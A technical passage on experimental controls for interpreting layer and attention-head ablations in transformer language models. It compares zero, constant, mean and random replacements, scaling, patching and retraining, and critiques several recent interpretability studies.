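Even ablations of small components need suitable comparisons before they can support a claim about function. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examined zero ablation of single heads in GPT-2 small and found that a natural way to code it does not isolate a head, because it zeroes part of the attention output after the output projection has mixed all 12 heads. With a corrected method, five heads had larger effects on a copying task than random heads or other heads in the same layer, and this result held on new data. The evidence that those five heads were specific to copying was not robust.

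## How to test which cause produced a large effect

The patching experiments on split words kept the current token the same and changed only what came before it, so they could attribute an effect to context. A similar approach works for a whole layer. Each test below starts with a layer whose removal does great damage, restores or changes one aspect of its output, and measures how much damage remains.

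### Seven tests and their predictions

All the tests should use the same measure, preferably loss in nats, and the same texts. Those texts should not be used to compute any averages or fit any replacements. The table shows the results to expect for layer 0 under each of four possible causes. In the first three rows, "damage" means the damage left after the change.

| Test | The model needs context | The model needs the re-encoded token | The model needs a constant signal | Zeros themselves disturb the model |
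|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the best constant instead of zero | High damage | High damage | Much less damage | Much less damage |
| Keep the true output at the first position | High damage | High damage | Much less damage if the signal is there | Less damage if the disturbance starts there |
| Use the average output for the current token | High damage | Little damage | Little damage if the averages keep the signal | Little damage |
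| Add a random change of equal size | Less harm than removal | Less harm than removal | Less harm than removal | Similar harm if any unfamiliar change is harmful |
| Scale the output down gradually | Harm grows as the stream turns | Harm grows as the stream turns | Sudden harm close to zero if the signal is a massive activation | Harm mostly close to zero |
| Copy the output from a matched input | Prediction moves towards the other text | Hardly any effect | Hardly any effect | Hardly any effect |
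| Fit a simple replacement | Works only if it can use context | One vector per token works | One fixed vector works | One fixed vector works |

The table has no column for amplification by later layers because amplification can increase the damage from any of these causes. The random change and the gradual scaling give the best evidence about amplification.

### Changing what replaces the output

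The easiest test is to repeat the ablation with several replacement values, including zero, the mean at each position and the best constant. If the effect is much smaller with the best constant than with zero, this could mean either that the model depends on a constant signal or that zeros disrupt it. A constant may also lower the loss by making common words more probable, without restoring anything that layer 0 normally provides.

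Two runs can help separate these possibilities. One zeroes the layer's output everywhere except the first position, and the other zeroes it only at that position. If the damage nearly disappears when the first position keeps its true output, and is almost complete when only that position is zeroed, most of the damage comes from there, probably through an attention sink. Some models also have massive activations at the first full stop or line break, so a thorough test would keep the true output there too. If both runs do similar damage, the two kinds of damage may overlap.

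Replacing the layer's output with its token-conditional mean then tests how much of the layer's effect a lookup table from tokens to outputs could reproduce. The first position should have its own mean, because otherwise damage from losing an attention sink could be mistaken for damage from losing context.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used mean replacement to interpret a different effect in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*. They found that removing two nearby layers, outside the most critical ones, usually does more damage than the two separate removals added together. This extra damage remained when they replaced each removed layer with its mean update, and they conclude that it comes from lost computation. Their test makes a missing constant an unlikely explanation, but mean replacement also removes the token-specific part of each update. The lost "computation" could therefore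 include re-encoding the current token.

### An invented example

Suppose that replacing layer 0's output with zero raises a model's loss by 6.0 nats, replacing it with the best constant raises the loss by 4.0 nats, and replacing it with the token-conditional mean raises the loss by 0.4 nats.

The difference of 2.0 between the effects of zero ablation and ablation with the best constant suggests that zeroing removes a constant signal, causes a disturbance, or both. If zeroing every position except the first also had an effect of about 4.0, the attention sink would be the most likely explanation.

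The difference of 3.6 between the best constant and the token-conditional mean is good evidence for re-encoding, because the token-conditional replacement varies only with the current token and no fixed vector can bring the damage below 4.0. If the search did not find the best constant, though, the difference of 2.0 is an underestimate and the difference of 3.6 is an overestimate.

Only the remaining 0.4 might show a need for context. It is small next to 6.0, but it still raises perplexity by 49%, which is a substantial increase for a language model.

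It would be wrong to conclude that the layer's effect is 33% constant signal, 60% token encoding and 7% context. The benefit of restoring one part depends on which other parts are present. Take the split f_0 = μ + t(w) + r again, and suppose that further runs gave these results:

| Replacement for layer 0's output | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 6.0 |
| t(w) alone | 5.8 |
| μ alone | 5.0 |
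| μ + t(w) | 0.4 |

Restoring t(w) first lowers the damage by only 0.2, but restoring it after μ lowers the damage by 4.6. This could happen if later layers can use the token encoding t(w) only when the constant μ keeps their attention stable. Because the effect of restoring t(w) depends on the order, neither number is its true share of the damage.

The best constant is also not part of layer 0's normal output. Going from it to the token-conditional mean replaces one vector with another, so the 3.6 does not measure the effect of adding t(w) to something already there.

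In real models, too, the effects of separate ablations don't simply add up. Su and colleagues call a group of layers critical if removing it alone more than doubles perplexity. Removing two critical groups together raises the loss by much less than the sum of their separate effects, because the loss levels off once the model has failed. A 6.0-nat collapse may likewise understate the harm from each missing part.

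The last 0.4 may include disturbance because an average vector need not resemble any vector the model normally produces. Averaging cancels the parts that vary with context, so the result is usually shorter than a real output. If μ + t(w) has a norm of 5 and the remainder r is perpendicular to it with a norm of 3, a real output has a norm of √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8. The replacement is 14% shorter, which gives the raw embedding slightly more weight after normalisation.

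Searching for the best vector for each token can reduce this disturbance, just as optimal ablation searches for the best single constant. The token averages are one possible choice of vectors, so the best choice can't do more damage. If it lowered the damage from 0.4 to 0.15 nats, at least 0.25 nats would have come from using averages rather than from the lack of context. The remaining 0.15 nats could still include some disturbance, since even the best vectors may cause some.

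### Random changes of equal size

One way to test whether the model is fragile just after layer 0 is to keep the layer's output and add a random vector with the same norm at each position. If this does about as much damage as removing the output, the removal score may mostly reflect sensitivity to any large change. If it does far less damage, the particular vector that layer 0 writes must matter.

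Vectors of equal norm don't always change the next layer's input equally. In the earlier example, with an embedding of norm 3 and a layer 0 output of norm 6, removing the output turned the stream by 63 degrees. Adding a random vector of norm 6 at right angles to the whole stream would turn it by only 42 degrees, and the vector would need a norm of 13.4 to turn it by 63 degrees. A good control would also match the angle, and rescale the result so that a difference in stream length doesn't affect later layers.

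The choice of random direction also matters. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment with sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a combination of a few learned features. Replacing an early activation with this approximation changed predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, so the approximation's errors seemed unusually harmful.

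But *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that much of the difference came from the control. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, while the original control chose all directions with equal probability. When the random directions matched this variation, or pointed towards other real activations, their effects were generally closer to those of the approximation, though how close varied between layers. A uniformly random vector is therefore too mild a control, and it could make removing layer 0 look unusually damaging when many realistic changes would do similar damage.

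The number of altered dimensions is a poor measure of the size of a disturbance. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) altered the residual stream about an eighth of the way through several models. Halving thousands of dimensions and randomising about four dimensions closely tied to the prediction had indistinguishable effects, each with a KL divergence of about 0.05.

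### What survives the removal of one direction

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tests a related kind of ablation, which removes the direction that a probe uses. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some quantity from a model's internal state. Researchers often treat the drop in accuracy after this ablation as a measure of how much the model needs that quantity.

Jiang trained small four-layer transformers on three tasks, including tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After removing the probe's direction, he trained a new probe on the altered activations. In the stream after layer 0, the new probe's accuracy on bracket depth was 1.000, the same as before. Across all tasks and models, accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value in 58 of 60 runs.

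A model with two copies of the same quantity y shows why. Its state is

h = (y, y)

If the probe uses the first copy, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so y is still present and a new probe can recover it from the second copy. The model fails if its later layers use the first copy and succeeds if they use the second.

Bypassing layer 0 leaves the embedding as a second copy of the token, so for token identity it tests only whether the model needs layer 0's version. The bypass also removes the context that layer 0 would have gathered from earlier tokens, which the embedding doesn't contain. A probe trained to predict the preceding token from the residual stream after layer 1 or 2 would show how soon later attention makes up for this loss.

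To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang removed one probe direction after another, training a new probe each time. He compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. These are the results for the transformer's layer 0 on bracket depth, where the stream has 128 dimensions and the drop is a share of the accuracy above chance:

| Directions removed | Drop with probe directions | Drop with random directions |
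|---|---|---|
| 32 | 83% | 4% |
| 100 | 93% | 59% |

Removing 32 random directions as a control is harmless, so its difference from the ablation is clear. Removing 100 random directions destroys most of the model's accuracy. The same could happen when a random vector as large as layer 0's output is added to the residual stream. If both the ablation and its control break the model, both need to be repeated at a smaller size.

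Jiang also removed single random directions, matched to the probe's direction by how much the activations vary along them. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.4% of its margin above chance, so the harm from removing the probe directions was specific to those directions, even though the information remained after their removal. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a direction is necessary and whether the information is necessary.

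More thorough removal has limits too. Information may survive in a form that a linear probe can't detect, and damage at one layer doesn't show that the computation happens there. In one run on a task about odd and even counts, removing 23 directions left a new probe at chance accuracy but didn't harm the model's performance.

### Controls for depth in recent studies

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They zeroed highly ranked attention heads and MLP dimensions in layers 2–8 and tested the models on Countdown, which requires building an arithmetic expression for a target number. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 35.2%. It was 89.4% in the controls, which removed an equal number of random dimensions or components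 from layers 16–24.

The late-layer control doesn't account for depth. A change at layer 2 passes through many more layers than a change at layer 16, which is why Gromov and colleagues expect shallow layers to be harder to remove. Comparing early components with those from layers 16–24 can show that removing the early ones does more damage, but not whether their function or their position is the cause.

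Random dimensions could control for depth if they came from layers 2–8, but Kong and colleagues don't state which layers the dimensions came from. They also give a single accuracy for both controls. Even random dimensions from the right layers might have much smaller outputs than the highly ranked components, since the ranking method favours components whose activations change a lot between inputs. A better control would use the same number of heads and MLP dimensions from each early layer, with outputs of similar size, and its result would be reported separately.

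Kong and colleagues used a similar comparison for indirect object identification. Removing the connections that a diffusion model shared with its left-to-right original lowered accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared connections left it at 92.4%. This comparison controls for the number of connections removed, but not for their depth or strength.

The Countdown experiment also leaves layers 0 and 1 intact, so it can't explain a spike at layer 0. Its starting accuracy is 91.2%, but the two diffusion models solve only 47.7% and 32.2% of the full Countdown set, so the ablation must have used a more favourable selection of problems.

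Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied how models distinguish the two meanings of words such as "bank". They measured how much of the difference between the meanings disappeared when they zeroed a layer. They exempted the first two, three or four layers from this test so that the results would reflect computation and not a disrupted flow of information from the embedding.

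Exempting some layers is reasonable for a study of word meanings, but it doesn't show that the damage in those layers has a different cause. The experiment zeroes one layer at a time, so exempting a layer only leaves it out of the results and can't change the effect of zeroing layer 10. When Scott and colleagues compared different numbers of exempted layers, they were mostly comparing averages over different sets of layers.

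The exemption also didn't remove the early vulnerability. In GPT-2 small, zeroing the early layers that remained in the test erased almost all the difference between meanings, while zeroing late layers erased about 10% of it. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing erased nearly 100% of the difference until about layer 30. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablation erased only about 8% of the difference between internal states when applied to early layers and 14% when applied to middle layers, but the predictions for the two meanings became similar to almost the same degree wherever the ablation took place.

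Scott and colleagues describe the operation as zeroing the residual stream. If they had done so at every position, no later layer could have distinguished the two sentences, and the loss would have been 100% at every depth. The low values in late layers suggest a narrower intervention, such as zeroing only the layer's update. These are very different tests, so the depth profile is hard to interpret without knowing which one they ran.

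### Scaling the output gradually

Gradual scaling multiplies layer 0's output f_0 by a factor s and lowers s from 1 to 0. For any s above zero, the output keeps the same direction and information, so damage at s = 0.1 comes from the weaker signal.

Normalisation makes the curve uneven even without any threshold in the later layers. For the same embedding (norm 3) and layer output (norm 6), the stream turns as follows:

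| Strength of the output, s | Turn from the normal stream |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13° |
| 1 | 0° |
| 0.5 | 18° |
| 0.25 | 37° |
| 0 | 63° |

Halving the output turns the stream less than a third as far as removing it does. Doubling the output changes the stream by the same amount as removing the output, but turns it only a fifth as far. A sharp rise in damage as s nears zero may therefore reflect the geometry of normalisation. Plotting the damage against both s and the angle would show whether later layers add their own threshold.

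A massive activation should produce a much more abrupt curve. In Llama-2-7B, the two largest entries at the first position have a combined norm of about 2,970, which is still about 30 at 1% of their normal strength. If the other 4,094 entries are each about 0.2, their combined norm is about 13, so the two massive entries still dominate the normalised vector. The sink might then persist until almost all of the signal is gone. If damage rises steadily from s = 0.9 onwards, a massive activation probably isn't the main cause.

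In SmolLM2-135M, Wietrzykowski scaled down nine "redundant" layers together, probably including the first and last. At 90% strength, perplexity rose from 22.60 to 26.95, an increase of 0.18 nats in loss. The increase was 3.7 nats at 70% strength and 8.3 nats at 50%, where the loss was worse than that of a uniform guess. He concludes that these layers make small corrections whose direction the model depends on.

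However, the curve is steeper than it would be if he had scaled the layers' outputs instead of their weights. The MLP in this model multiplies its input by weights in three places, so scaling all of them to 70% reduces its output to roughly 0.7³, or 34%, of its original size. Scaling the attention weights also makes attention less selective. Since all nine layers changed together, the result doesn't show how the model responds to weakening layer 0 alone. A better test would run layer 0 normally and scale only its final output.

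### Copying the output from a matched input

The most direct test of whether the model uses r, the context-dependent part of layer 0's output, is to copy the layer's output between texts with the same current token. This changes only r, as in the split-word experiments. Only the layer's output should be copied, because the whole residual stream also includes the outputs of earlier layers.

The texts must differ before the position where the state is copied. One pair in the study by Scott and colleagues is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". In a model that reads from left to right, every layer has the same state at "bank" in both sentences because the difference comes later, so copying that state can't change anything. The effects they measured must come from other pairs or from a later position.

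Scott and colleagues copied the whole stream at one position and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those for the other meaning. In GPT-2 small, when they copied in one direction, the match rose from 34% in early layers to 97% in late layers. The 34% match may mean that the copying had no effect, since the selection rules allowed the two original predictions to overlap by up to 40%.

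The high figure for late layers is also partly guaranteed. If the prediction is read from the copied position, copying the stream after the final layer copies the whole prediction. Jiang uses this case only to check that his code works. In his Mamba model, copying after the final layer recovered exactly 100% of the difference between two inputs, and copying one layer earlier recovered 97.5% on the odd-or-even task. Effects that rise with depth therefore show where information has accumulated, not which layer computed it.

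A null result for layer 0 would apply only to the contexts tested. A model's predictions might depend on the first piece of a split word even if they don't depend on a preceding adjective, so the test should include several kinds of text.

### Fitting a replacement or retraining

Replacing the layer with a fitted function tests how simple a function can do the layer's job. In order of increasing complexity, the replacement can be one fixed vector, one vector per token, a linear map or a small network. For layer 0, a natural version is to remove the layer and train only a new input embedding table, with all other weights fixed. If the model ties its input and output embeddings, the output matrix must first be separated from the input table. If the new table restores the predictions, layer 0 was working largely as an extended embedding.

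Su and colleagues tested linear replacements, but their method can't repair layer 0 because it adjusts the MLP just before the removed layers to imitate their output, and no MLP comes before layer 0. They divided each of four models into groups of two layers and tested about 53,000 combinations of removed groups. Three to five groups per model were critical, usually the first ones, and the best combinations without repair always kept the critical groups.

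Their tests on the 64-layer Qwen3.8-27B give some evidence about early layers other than layer 0. The full model had a perplexity of 10.1. When an older selection method chose 16 layers near the start of the model, perplexity after a linear repair was 28.7. When 16 layers were chosen by testing each candidate with its repair, perplexity was 13.3. The repair therefore left about 1.04 nats of damage in the first case and 0.28 in the second.

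*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports how well a linear map fits individual layers of Mistral 7B. The map explained only 17% of the variance at layer 0, 45% at layer 5, 64% at layer 25 and 93% at layer 31. In GPT-2, a linear map explained about 95% at every depth. Replacing Mistral's layer 31 with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.71.

A poor linear fit at layer 0 doesn't mean that the layer uses context, because a function of the current token alone can still be nonlinear. For example, a table with one entry per token can replace Pythia's first MLP exactly, but *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* reports that a linear map explains only 92% of the variance in that MLP's output in Pythia-160m.

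The fit should also use the layer's update, not the whole stream after it. The skip path is linear, so including it can make a layer look more linear than it is. This might explain why one study finds GPT-2's layers about 95% linear throughout, while the linear fit in the other explains only 22–40% of the variance in the MLPs of layers 5–9.

Replacing single MLPs with linear maps shows no common pattern with depth:

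| Model | Perplexity increase at layer 1 | Perplexity increase at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +1.1 | +5.5 |
| Pythia-160m | +63 | +12 |
| llama-160m | +19 | +8.8 |

Poor fitting can also make a simple replacement look inadequate. For the layer 1 MLP of GPT-2, a linear map explained 25% of the variance after 3,000 training steps, but the exact solution explained 95%. Training took about 50,000 steps to reach that level. Before concluding that layer 0 is too complex for a given replacement, a researcher should check that the fit has converged.

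Brief retraining lets the model adapt to the loss of a layer, but it needs a control, because a general improvement from extra training could be mistaken for recovery. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* uses a good one, giving the original MLP the same 200 training steps as its replacement.

Wietrzykowski's recovery test on SmolLM2-135M added noise to one layer and retrained only that layer. For several layers, the retrained model had lower perplexity than the undamaged model, so the training must have done more than repair the damage. The table gives his results converted to nats above the original loss.

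| Layer | Damage after noise | Damage after training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 12% |
| 11 | 5.25 | 2.05 | 61% |
| 29 | 4.04 | 0.61 | 85% |

Layer 11 was the most damaged layer, but it recovered a larger share of its damage than layer 0 and a far larger share than layer 1, so by this measure it was not the hardest to repair. Wietrzykowski calls it practically unrecoverable because the final perplexity is still 7.8 times the original. The test damaged the layers with noise, so each kept part of its original weights, and recovery after complete removal could be much slower.

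Other retraining experiments mostly avoid the first layers or don't report results by depth. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) replaced the MLPs of layers 4–15 one at a time with fixed linear maps and trained the rest of the model for 50 steps after each replacement. Men and colleagues replaced a whole set of removed layers in Llama-2-7B with small MLPs and retrained the model. Its average benchmark score rose from 41.22 to 43.16, compared with 47.78 for the original model, but its summary-writing score recovered only to 4.89, about a quarter of the original model's.

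Retraining can also reduce the differences between the effects of removing different layers. When Su and colleagues trained their shortened models for 200 steps, the advantage of choosing better layers to remove shrank, to 1–2% of perplexity in Qwen3-1.7B. Comparing the models only after training could have hidden most of the original difference between the layers.

Recovery shows that the model can relearn a function, not that the missing layer did nothing. Suppose layer 0 works entirely as a table of token vectors. After its removal, training could write the same vectors into the embedding table or change layer 1 to produce them, and the predictions would return to normal even though the original model depended on layer 0. Recovery after retraining only a small table is good evidence that the lost function was simple, but if the whole model was retrained, recovery mainly shows that different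 weights can perform the same function. Failure to recover is also ambiguous, because 200 steps may be too few to relearn even a simple function.
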